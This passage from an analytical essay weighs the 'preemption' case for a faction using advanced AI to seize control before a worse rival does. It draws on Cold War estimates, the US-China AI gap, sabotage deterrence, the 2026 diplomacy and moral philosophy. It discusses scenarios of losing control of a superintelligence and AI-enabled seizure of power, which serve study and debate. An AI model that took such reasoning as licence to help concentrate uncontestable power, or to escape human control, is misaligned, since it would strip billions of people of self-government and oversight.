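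A worse underestimate followed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned developing and stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989.

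The Soviets made the opposite mistake and overestimated the American threat, while secretly running a banned biological weapons programme of their own. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director, had believed that the United States was secretly continuing the programme President Nixon had ended in 1969. He changed his mind only when he toured American sites in December 1991.

### What a handful of cases can show

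These cases do not establish that governments usually exaggerate threats. People remember them because the errors were dramatic, and nobody has a complete list of the forecasts that were about right. The September 1961 estimate, for example, predicted 75 to 125 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1963, and later counts put the number at about 100. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared the Pentagon's forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that the forecasts had usually been too low. Sputnik had made analysts too alarmed, and embarrassment over the missile gap may then have made them too cautious.

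A threat may have been real even if it never materialised. Suppose that three rivals each independently had a 40% chance of doing what people feared. There would be a 22% chance that none of them would do it, and people who had given the correct odds would then look like alarmists. A forecast that a rival will have 500 missiles is easier to judge than a probability, because somebody can eventually count the missiles.

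Estimates of the Soviet threat were off by years in 1949 and by a factor of six or more in 1960, so a faction should doubt any estimate that puts the threat probability only slightly above the level at which it would act. In 1949 analysts misjudged how fast the Soviets could build a bomb. In the 1960 missile gap estimates, they understood the technology fairly well but misjudged what Soviet leaders had decided to do with it. All of these cases concern foreign states, and there is no comparable record for judging the fear that the head of an AI company will seize control.

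### How far behind China is

Most public evidence about China's position in AI concerns the quality of its models or its supply of chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. It measured the gap as the time a Chinese model took to match an American model's score on an index that combines many tests of ability. ChinaTalk later estimated a gap of six or seven months. Such comparisons mostly leave out unreleased models, and they cannot show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from copying.

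The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's testing body, ran DeepSeek's models itself in 2025 and found that the best American models did better on nearly every test, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. This is a more direct comparison, but it covers only one Chinese company, and the models are now old. The center is also part of the Department of Commerce, whose job includes promoting American industry.

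The gap in computing power looks much larger. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce only 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. These figures compare the total rated performance of each company's chips. They leave out Google's and Amazon's chips on the American side, and other chipmakers' chips, smuggled chips, and American chips rented in Southeast Asia on the Chinese side. Anthropic also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, but only if it tightened its controls.

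A country with far fewer chips can thus have models that are only months behind. Anthropic attributes this to talent, evading the controls and copying. If having more chips also widens the lead over time, as Anthropic expects, the current gap in models understates the American advantage. But neither the model scores nor the chip figures measure how quickly each country puts AI to use.

The threat probability these figures imply depends on what "holding back" means. If American companies stopped all development while China continued, a seven-month lead would offer little protection. If the United States instead kept building AI but declined to take uncontestable control, its lead would make a Chinese seizure less likely. The figures are then a reason for the United States not to panic, even though they show China close behind.

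After catching up, a rival would still have to try to take control and succeed. If, to use invented numbers, China has a 50% chance of gaining a large lead, its leaders have a 40% chance of then trying to take control, and an attempt has a 50% chance of success, the threat probability is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. That is well below the illustrative action threshold of 40%. Even if China were certain to gain the lead, the threat probability would rise only to 20%. Testing models and counting chips can help estimate the chance of a lead, but the threat probability depends just as much on what China's leaders want.

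### Whether Beijing is racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that China is not in the race that Americans describe. He concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this conclusion and agree with it. They also see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than during the nuclear arms race.

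Chinese policy documents give this view some support. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. The government's "AI Plus" plan, published that August, aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services, and sets a target of more than 90% adoption for new AI devices and agents by 2030. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years and wanted to use it to rule the world might focus less on such applications.

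Some evidence does suggest that China is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI). A Politburo statement of April 2023 called for attention to "general artificial intelligence", though the Chinese phrase can also mean AI with many uses. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that his company's goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the ultimate aim. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University argued in 2025 that the Chinese state also supports other routes to AGI, including a large project in Wuhan to build AI into city life. Chinese authorities have reportedly advised leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States, which may mean that the government has begun to treat their knowledge as a strategic secret.

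Anthropic calls the Chinese Communist Party "highly motivated" to make China the leading AI power, and points to the tens of billions of dollars Beijing has spent on AI and chips. It says major chip programmes began years before the American controls, so China's ambition is not simply a reaction to them. It also says Chinese developers seem to be keeping their best models private, which weakens the argument from openness. This is good evidence that China wants to lead but much weaker evidence that it plans to seize control, because a government that wanted only prosperity, a modern army and independence from foreign suppliers would spend money on the same things.

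Public documents are a poor guide to secret intentions, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. Suppose a government with purely economic aims would publish a plan like AI Plus 90% of the time, and one secretly racing to superintelligence would do so 70% of the time. An observer who thought a secret race was 50% likely should lower that estimate only to 44% after seeing such a plan.

Physical evidence would be more informative. A country short of chips and determined to reach superintelligence first would probably gather them into one or two protected projects, stop its best developers from publishing, and give those projects priority over ordinary business. Outsiders could detect some of this from power use, construction and staff movements. They might still miss a better algorithm, the modern equivalent of the possible shortcut that kept Rotblat at Los Alamos.

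On present evidence, China is trying hard to lead in AI and some of its companies want to build superintelligence, but nobody has publicly shown that its leaders have adopted a plan to use it to take control. They could adopt one quickly, especially if they came to fear that the United States would seize control. Anyone making the preemption argument today should therefore treat a Chinese decision to race as uncertain.

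### Who gains from a high estimate

Rendall and colleagues observe that much of the lobbying for an AI race comes from technology companies. They compare this to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. AI companies know more than almost anyone about what their systems can do, just as the Air Force did about missiles. A frightening estimate of the threat from China can bring them contracts, cheaper energy and lighter regulation, and can protect companies such as Anthropic from cheaper Chinese competitors.

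Some groups benefit from low estimates of the threat from China. Nvidia wants to sell chips there, and researchers who favour a slowdown can argue for one more easily if China is not racing. Chinese officials have an interest in appearing peaceful and in persuading Washington that export controls do not work. But Anthropic notes that Chinese AI executives complain that a shortage of chips is holding them back. Anthropic treats these complaints as confirmation that the controls work, though executives who want more chips also have a reason to complain.

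Disinterested people also make mistakes, as Rotblat did in fearing a German bomb. But a source's interests should affect how much weight its claims get. A company's warning about Chinese progress would be more convincing if giving it cost the company money than if it came with a request for help.

The American government's conduct suggests that it does not fully believe the highest estimates of the threat from China. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened controls on powerful chips, for example by allowing Nvidia's H200 to go to China under certain conditions. Officials who expected China to use those chips to seize control of the world would be unlikely to allow their sale at any price. The officials may be careless or divided, but a faction that argues for preemption while its government allows these sales has to explain why that government is less afraid.

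## Whether acting first would stop the rival, and what else might

A faction could gain nothing by acting first, even if it is right that its rival is dangerous and that its own rule would be tolerable. To stop the rival for good, it has to build a large enough lead in AI, protect that lead from theft and copying, turn it into power that others cannot resist, and stay in command of the systems it has built. Premise 3 holds only if the faction can do all of this. Premise 5 fails if the faction could have stopped the rival without taking control itself.

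### From a lead to lasting control

By public estimates, China's best models are about seven months behind American ones. The leads that people describe as decisive are longer. Aschenbrenner spoke of one to three years, and Amodei of three. The American lead would therefore have to grow to be decisive, and researchers disagree about whether it will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Brundage and Werner (2025) that extra computing power and data bring smaller and smaller gains. The leader then has to work harder for each improvement than a follower does, and the follower can also train on the leader's outputs. The lead could still widen if AI systems found more efficient ways to train their successors, which then did the same, but only until there were no more efficiency gains to find.

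The leader would also have to stop rivals from stealing its models. A 2024 RAND framework defines five levels of security, and only the highest would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the general view in 2025 was that AI companies had reached level two or three, and they could not get to four or five within a few months. One theft might not end the lead. The thief would need chips and skilled people to run and improve the stolen model, so a country with far less computing power could soon fall behind again. But if it could steal each new model as it appeared, the leader would never get far ahead.

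Better AI does not immediately produce a stronger army. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argued from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that AI is unlikely to bring sudden military dominance. A country with brilliant designs still has to manufacture drones and missiles in large numbers, and progress in robotics has been slow. People who expect faster results usually think AI will defeat nuclear deterrents, but Rendall and colleagues note that other analysts expect spies to make any such advantage short-lived. A state that feared losing its deterrent might also automate the decision to launch. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent, and Rendall and colleagues think automation could appeal to weaker states that are falling behind.

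A rival can also attack before the leader has won. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a state about to be left behind would consider sabotaging or even bombing data centres, and that the leader could not currently prevent this. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a government that expects superintelligence to be decisive should assume that its rival expects the same and has strong reason to strike while it can. If so, the risk of war is highest just before the leader would become safe from attack.

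The faction must also control its own AI, which becomes harder if AI systems rapidly improve themselves. That process would make the faction's lead decisive, but would leave it less time to check each new system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that such an explosion in capability might leave no human group in charge. *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark's 2024 essay against the entente strategy, centres on this problem. Tegmark argued that people were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, and called the contest a suicide race because both sides lose if either one finishes.

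Some people who wanted to win the race now share part of this worry. Alexandr Wang, who bought the "AI war" advertisement in 2025, later became Meta's chief AI officer. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he published an essay in November 2026 saying he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Nobody has built such a system, so neither Tegmark nor Wang can prove that people would lose control of it. But a faction that claims it would keep control has no proof either, and it would have to control every later system as well as the first.

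### Which failures matter most

Some of these failures count more heavily against acting than others. In the earlier example, a world without a seizure is worth 100, the faction's rule 60 and the rival's rule 0. Suppose the faction has an 80% chance of gaining a large enough lead, and the same chance of completing each later step (protecting the lead, turning it into military power and controlling the AI) if it has completed the ones before. The whole attempt then has only a 41% chance of success.

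If the lead is too small, or somebody steals it, or it brings no military power, nobody has seized control, and the faction may be roughly where it would have been if it had not acted. Losing control of a powerful AI is much worse. If that outcome is worth 0, the action threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.52, and it would be 0.52 even if the faction were certain to complete the earlier steps.

A failed bid for control is unlikely to be harmless, though, if the rival notices it. If the failure makes the rival 20 percentage points more likely to seize control later, the threshold rises to 0.71. A faction that is unsure whether its lead would be large enough therefore has to consider how its rival would respond to an attempt.

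### What the critics of racing have shown

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum correct the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma that people use to argue for racing. They lower the payoff when both countries race because of the danger, and they lower the payoff from racing alone because the winner might not gain dominance.

| What a country gets | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
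|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual argument | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After both corrections | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

They correctly conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, the one that is better whatever the rival does. But in the corrected table racing is never worse than not racing, and it is better if the rival races. A country with these payoffs would do slightly better to race if it thought there was even a small chance its rival would race.

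The case for restraint therefore depends on something the table leaves out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that human extinction might be far worse than a rival's dominance, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race. Suppose the rival has a 20% chance of racing if the country holds back and a 60% chance if the country races. With the table's payoffs, holding back then has an expected value of 2.4 and racing 1.8, so restraint is better. This will not persuade anyone who thinks the rival would race regardless.

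Their arguments about safety don't depend on the rival's plans. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as much time to learn from each frontier system before a more dangerous one replaces it. The arguments also draw on a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as its capabilities stay below the level that developers know how to handle. Tests can warn developers that they are approaching this level, but the warning is useless if the race keeps them from stopping.

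Other dangers need laws, treaties and public debate, which AI can speed up only to a limited extent. A race also encourages secrecy, so the public knows less about the issues it needs to debate.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state that saw a rival close to dominance would fear for its survival and wreck the rival's project. It would use covert sabotage if possible, open cyberattack if necessary, and bomb data centres as a last resort. If every state knew this, none would have much reason to seek dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

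The proposal does not require the sides to trust each other or agree on which is better, since it would deny superintelligence to everyone. It also directly undermines premise 3, because a faction that tried to take control would only get its own data centres wrecked. Wang put his name to the proposal two months after his advertisement appeared.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that sabotage deserves study but could only slow AI down. Chips and algorithms would continue to improve, and eventually a project would no longer need a huge data centre that an enemy could find and attack. Nuclear deterrence lasted partly because the weapons changed slowly. AI changes faster, so a state that deterred its rival from building one system would soon face a more efficient one.

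They also worry that better defences could make nuclear war more likely. A well-guarded project, with many AIs finding and fixing its weaknesses, might become almost immune to spies and hackers. Its rivals could then threaten it only with missiles, and a state that wrongly believed a particular building held a nearly finished superintelligence might start a nuclear war by attacking it. Deterrence also fails if the leader does not realise that its rivals are alarmed enough to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that a race also increases the risk of nuclear war, and do not claim to know which risk is greater.

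The unilateralist's curse adds a difficulty, because any state with good enough hackers or missiles could attack a project alone, so the most frightened one would decide for all. If five states watched a harmless project and were as prone to error as the five factions in the earlier example, there would be a 29% chance that at least one attacked it. Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that a mistake matters less here because covert sabotage does much less damage than a seizure of control. That is right as long as the victim does not retaliate.

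If only one country could wreck every foreign AI project through sabotage while protecting its own, it would be close to seizing control of advanced AI, whatever it called its policy.

### Would a wide lead make things safer?

Supporters of an American lead can accept much of this criticism and reply that it assumes a close race. With a wide lead, developers could stop after an alarming test result, as Carlsmith's model requires, without falling behind, and their government would have an advantage to trade away in negotiations.

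This is a good argument for having a lead but a weak one for seizing control. A leader that uses six months of its lead for safety work lets its rivals catch up by as much as six months, which moves it further from a decisive advantage the more it does this. Someone who wants a lead for safety should therefore be willing to let it shrink.

Researchers could investigate whether leading developers would use their lead for safety. The gap between American and Chinese models has varied since 2023. If American companies tested their models for longer or delayed more releases when the gap was wide, that would support the claim that they would. If they didn't, the most likely reason would be that they were racing each other.

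The value of extra time is also uncertain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a common view that safety research depends on having more capable systems, both to study and to use as assistants. On this view, researchers would learn little from a delay long before superintelligence, and a lead is most useful if the leader saves it until dangerous systems exist. Researchers could test this by checking whether they are still learning much about a model's safety a year after its release.

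Diplomacy offers some mixed evidence about how a rival responds to being behind. American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024, when the United States was ahead and was restricting chip exports. The Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to the export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Yet that November, both sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

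Alarm in Washington and Beijing about Anthropic's Mythos revived the talks in 2026. Mythos showed both that AI had become dangerous and that an American company had reached that point first, so it is unclear whether fear or American strength brought China back. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, believes Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to approve talks. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is still close enough to think it can catch up, which complicates cooperation.

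Both remarks suggest that a wider lead would help. Salib argues that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently second, which suggests that a wider lead helps only if the United States will trade some of it away. The way to test these views is to see whether China offers more as it falls further behind or when the United States offers to loosen its controls. The United States tightened them in November, while the talks were under way.

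### Stopping a rival without taking its place

The preemption argument starts from the claim that a rival must not gain control and concludes that the faction must gain it. But the rival can be stopped without the faction taking control, because a rival cannot dominate a world in which several other countries have good AI, secure weapons and working defences, even if none of them could dominate it either.

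Denying control to a rival reduces the threat probability and so improves the baseline. In the example with values of 100, 60 and 0, seizing control is worth 60 and holding back is worth 50 when the threat probability is 0.5. If better security and export controls reduced the threat probability to 0.3 and did 5 points of harm, that option would be worth 65, more than either of the others. Showing that doing nothing would be a mistake is therefore not enough to justify seizing control.

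The two aims can still overlap, because export controls meant only to hold a rival back could also help make a growing lead decisive. A government that says it only wants to hold its rival back could make that more believable by helping other countries defend themselves against its own power as well as the rival's.

### What the milder means ask of a hostile rival

Export controls do not need a rival's consent, but they work only if the rival cannot smuggle chips, rent them abroad or make its own. On 16 November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to American chips in overseas data centres. CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* describes this loophole. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under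 licence. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind.

A government racing to build superintelligence would presumably buy every good chip it could get. The small number of orders is therefore some evidence that Beijing puts independence from American suppliers ahead of speed. But Chinese companies might also have needed fewer H200s because they could rent better chips abroad. The new rule is meant to stop that, and if orders rise now that renting is harder, the second explanation will look more likely.

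Protecting AI from theft requires no cooperation from a rival and threatens nobody, so factions that disagree about almost everything else could support it. In November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, pledged to protect sensitive AI technology from theft and illegal transfer, according to etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026), a report from Hong Kong. China's Foreign Ministry objected to closed "small circles" in AI. But good security also protects a reckless project from sabotage and hides a dangerous one from view. Developers could reduce that problem by letting trusted outsiders inspect the work they keep secret.

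Defence works against a hostile rival only if the defender can keep up with the attacker. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say nobody yet knows whether AI will help hackers more than it helps the people who guard against them, and Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could make it easier to invent biological weapons. Some defences also reassure a rival more than others. Undetectable submarines protect a country without endangering its rival's deterrent, while a perfect missile shield would let its owner attack without fear of retaliation.

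Amodei's proposal to slow down only as much as the lead allows also needs no cooperation from a hostile rival, as long as the leader knows how far behind the rival is. A rival could hide its best models so that the democracies overestimate their lead and slow down too much. Anthropic already suspects Chinese developers of keeping their best models private. Slowing down a little at a time and watching the rival's chips, power stations and published results would limit the damage.

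Verified agreements require the most from a rival government, since it must accept inspections and believe that it would lose more by cheating than it gained. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which reveals cheating, from enforcement, which penalizes it. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point for enforcement but concede that few concrete proposals are strong enough for AI. Countries could also agree that nobody may train the most powerful systems without the consent of several others. That would restrain an overconfident government, but it would also give each of the others a veto.

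Aschenbrenner rejects treaties because a cheat who got a few months ahead might gain dominance. This objection depends on his view that a short lead is decisive. If dominance takes a lead of several years, as the doubts about theft and military power suggest, inspectors would have years to catch a cheat. People who doubt that racing would bring control therefore have a further reason to think that agreements could work.

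Tegmark proposes an alternative that needs less trust. The United States and China would each impose safety standards on their own companies, as they do on drug makers, because neither government wants its companies to lose control of AI. The two could then press other countries to do the same. A hostile rival would cooperate for selfish reasons, but only if it believed the danger was real. Chinese officials did not seem to believe this in 2024.

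### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, reverses the preemption argument. It promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter leaves the details to be worked out case by case, but gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI's stated reason is that a race late in AGI's development might leave no time for safety precautions.

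The promise does nothing about a hostile rival, since it covers only projects that OpenAI considers safe and well-meaning. It could help where several decent developers are racing partly because they fear the same outsider. If the others joined the leader, it would no longer have to rush to stay ahead of them, and it would gain researchers and computing power.

But OpenAI decides whether another project qualifies, and people tend to think too well of their own side. If five developers all made this promise and each considered the others careless, none would have to keep it. Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and OpenAI did not respond by helping Anthropic. It had no clear duty to, because "as early as" does not mean a better-than-even chance, but a competitor could easily find reasons like this to continue.

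Joining forces also concentrates power. A single project that had absorbed its most capable competitors would have less reason to race, but it would be better able to seize power, and fewer outsiders could check its work. The promise would be more useful if an independent body decided when it applied and the combined project accepted limits on what it could do with its AI.

### Where the US–China dialogue stands

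Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations. Days later, after the presidents met in Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost the same, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

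The incident channel could help keep an accident from being mistaken for a deliberate attack, as might happen if one country's AI agent accidentally broke into a hospital or a power station in the other. The channel doesn't require much goodwill, because even hostile governments usually want to avoid a war that neither intended. But they would have to agree on what counts as an incident and who answers the call, and by mid-November they had not published an answer to either question. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. A dishonest government could also use the channel to pass off a real attack as an accident.

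On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. This goes further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons and would address the danger that a frightened state might automate its retaliation. But VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks mentions it. According to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's account says that AI should remain under human control but names no limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

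None of this limits how fast either country develops AI or what it may do with a lead. Bessent said the agreement would not affect the competition, and that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Export controls had dominated the Swiss talks in 2024, but the presidents still met in Shenzhen three days after the United States introduced its rule on overseas data centres. This is a small sign that the controls and diplomacy can coexist. Beijing has not accepted the controls. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* reports that on 1 December China's Commerce Ministry complained about the new rule and about American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups for alleged theft of trade secrets, which it said had no factual basis.

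The governments had confirmed another session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but by the start of December there was no widely reported outcome. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and their countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University advised the two sides in May to discuss chip exports separately from AI. But the AI talks take place within the trade consultations, so a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could interrupt them even if neither government had changed its mind about AI.

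## Whether a worse alternative makes the act right

Even if every factual premise of the preemption argument is true, and a faction can stop a worse actor only by seizing control first, many people would still doubt that the faction is justified in taking power over billions who never agreed to it. Philosophers have debated similar doubts about weapons research since the 1970s, and lawyers have argued about striking first in war for much longer.

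### "If I don't, someone else will"

In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist named George, who has a new doctorate, poor health and small children to support. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a chemist who has no such scruples and will probably do the work more zealously. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much they add to total welfare, would tell George to take the job. Williams, in "A Critique of Utilitarianism", doubts that this is the right answer.

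Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, examined the excuse that a scientist may work on weapons because someone else would do the work anyway. He pointed out that someone can also always be found to work as a hired killer or a police torturer, so if the excuse justifies the scientist's work, it seems to justify theirs too. Yet he found the excuse very hard to refute if acts are judged by their consequences.

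The excuse covers two situations. If an equally keen chemist would otherwise take the job, George's taking it makes no difference to the weapons. If the other chemist would work harder, George does some good by taking the job, because he slows the research. The preemption argument depends on the faction doing this kind of good, which it can do only if it is better than its rival.

George's position also differs from that of a faction trying to take control of advanced AI. The laboratory will fill its one post whatever he does, so he keeps the keener chemist out by accepting it. But it is possible that nobody will ever seize control of AI, and building a powerful system does not in itself stop a rival from building another. George can also work slowly or resign, while a faction that had seized control could give it up only by trusting whoever took over.

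Glover thinks that people who use this excuse often overlook side effects. A scientist who refuses on principle makes weapons work a little less respectable, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some side effects reinforce themselves in what Glover calls a spiral, as when selling a currency lowers confidence in it and leads more people to sell. He admits that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might be right to take a weapons job. The leading AI developers are not obscure, and when one of them joins a race, others may conclude that careful people now find racing acceptable.

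A company might answer that its contribution to the race is too small to matter. Glover imagines a hundred bandits robbing a hundred villagers, each of whom has a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. If each bandit takes one villager's lunch, each has plainly harmed somebody. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice what any single bandit took, but all the villagers go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is one lunch. By the same reasoning, if ten companies together bring a dangerous system forward by a year, each is responsible for a tenth of the harm, even though hardly anyone would notice the roughly five weeks that each company contributed.

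### The lesser evil

Williams's other example gives a stronger reason to take part in a harmful act. Jim, a foreign visitor to a small South American town, finds a captain about to have twenty captives shot. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, all twenty will die. As Glover notes, Williams did not claim that Jim should refuse, only that it was not obvious that he should accept. Anyone who thinks Jim should shoot accepts that it can be right to do something terrible because somebody else would do worse.

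The consequentialist case for seizing control works the same way. In the earlier example, the faction's rule is worth 60, while holding back is worth only 40 if the threat probability is 0.6. A faction that held back would keep its principles, but other people would bear most of the expected 20-point loss.

Jim, however, knows far more than a faction would. He can see the soldiers, the captain has told him what will happen, and he has only two choices. A faction can only forecast what its rival will do, and it usually has several other options. Lesser-evil reasoning supports the least bad option available, so a faction that could have stopped its rival through better security or an agreement cannot use that reasoning to justify taking control.

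The justification also holds only while the greater evil remains a threat. The Roman Republic appointed dictators to deal with emergencies, traditionally for no more than six months, but in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. A faction that claims to be acting in an emergency should be able to say when it would give up control and who could force it to.

### Integrity, complicity and consent

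Williams objected that utilitarians leave out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what others do. On this view, George may refuse the job because it would betray his deepest commitments, even if the weapons research goes faster without him. A democracy might similarly refuse to rule other peoples by force, because it stands for government by consent.

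Glover discusses a similar principle from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn: lies may come into the world and even dominate it, but not through me. He admires people who live by this, but thinks they can end up keeping their consciences clear while other people suffer for it. He retells Dostoevsky's story of a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. An angel tries to pull her out by an onion, the only thing she ever gave to a beggar. When other sinners cling to her, she kicks them away, saying the onion is hers, and the onion breaks. Glover's objection applies more strongly to officials than to George. A private citizen may turn down a job on grounds of conscience, but a president who let a tyrant take over the world for that reason would have failed the people he was supposed to protect.

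Part of the objection still holds as a point about consequences. Glover warns that people who keep doing what they disapprove of, and keep lying about it, may be unable to confine the dishonesty to one part of their lives. A faction might have to prepare in secret for years to seize control, deceiving its legislature, its allies and much of its own staff. Its estimate of V_self should therefore take into account how its members would govern after years of such deception.

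People who help a faction, such as its engineers and investors, also face a charge of complicity. Politicians often defend selling weapons to oppressive regimes by saying that the victims would be no better off without the sale. Christensen (2022), in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument and thinks it often fails. *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, a related post on the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere, criticises exporters who intend to sell whether or not the sale makes a difference. Such exporters can hardly claim that they sell because it makes no difference.

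The same test applies to a faction. Would it stop if the worse actor dropped out? Rotblat stopped working on the atomic bomb once he knew that Germany had given up its own bomb project, but most of his colleagues at Los Alamos carried on. An AI company could show that it is sincere by announcing in advance what evidence about its rivals would make it slow down.

*The Sniper and the Psychopath* (MacIntosh, 2022) offers one possible reply to the charge of complicity. It defends the arms industry, even though the industry makes lethal weapons for profit. MacIntosh argues that the industry produces the tools a society needs for its defence, when pure altruists might be unable to act, and spares most people from morally compromising work. This is a reasonable defence of companies that supply their weapons to an elected government, but a poor defence of a group that might keep what it builds, because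 most people would then be spared the work but have no control over the result.

It is harder to answer the objection that a seizure of control would violate the rights of the people ruled without their consent. Jeff McMahan, a philosopher of war, considers a similar objection to preventive war, that its targets have not yet done anything that makes them liable to attack. According to the Mises Review, he would allow action against someone known to be planning an attack, but his view still rules out nearly all preventive wars in practice. A seizure of control would affect many people besides potential aggressors. Farmers in Kenya and voters in Brazil, who had threatened nobody, would lose the power to refuse the faction's orders.

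The faction can reply that these people would otherwise live under someone worse, also without their consent. That is a good reply if the rival is certain to seize control. But if the threat probability is 0.6, these people have a 40% chance of escaping anyone's domination, which the faction would take away.

One way to allow for their rights is to weigh harm that the faction does more heavily than harm it fails to prevent. In the example, the faction's rule is 40 points worse than a world without a seizure, and the rival's is 100 points worse. If the faction's own harm counts double, the probability of a rival seizure needed to justify acting rises from 0.4 to 0.8. If it counts more than two and a half times, even certainty that the rival would seize control would not justify acting. Philosophers disagree about whether to add such a weight and how large it should be, and a strict consequentialist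 would add none.

Consent would weaken the objection. In Williams's story, the captives understand their situation and beg Jim to accept the offer. A faction could ask people in other countries, without revealing its secret plan, whether they would want it to hold uncontested power if a worse actor were about to gain it. If it expects most of them to say no, it cannot claim to be in Jim's position.

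### The law and ethics of striking first

A government that acts on the preemption argument also sets an example. Williams thought that precedent hardly mattered in his cases, because Jim's situation is extraordinary and almost no one is watching George. But governments watch each other, and several are in similar positions, which is part of the reason for the rules about striking first.

In December 1837 British forces from Canada crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". This became known as the Caroline test, which requires that an attack be imminent and that force be necessary. The force must also be proportionate to the threat, as POGO's *Preemptive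 War and International Law* explains.

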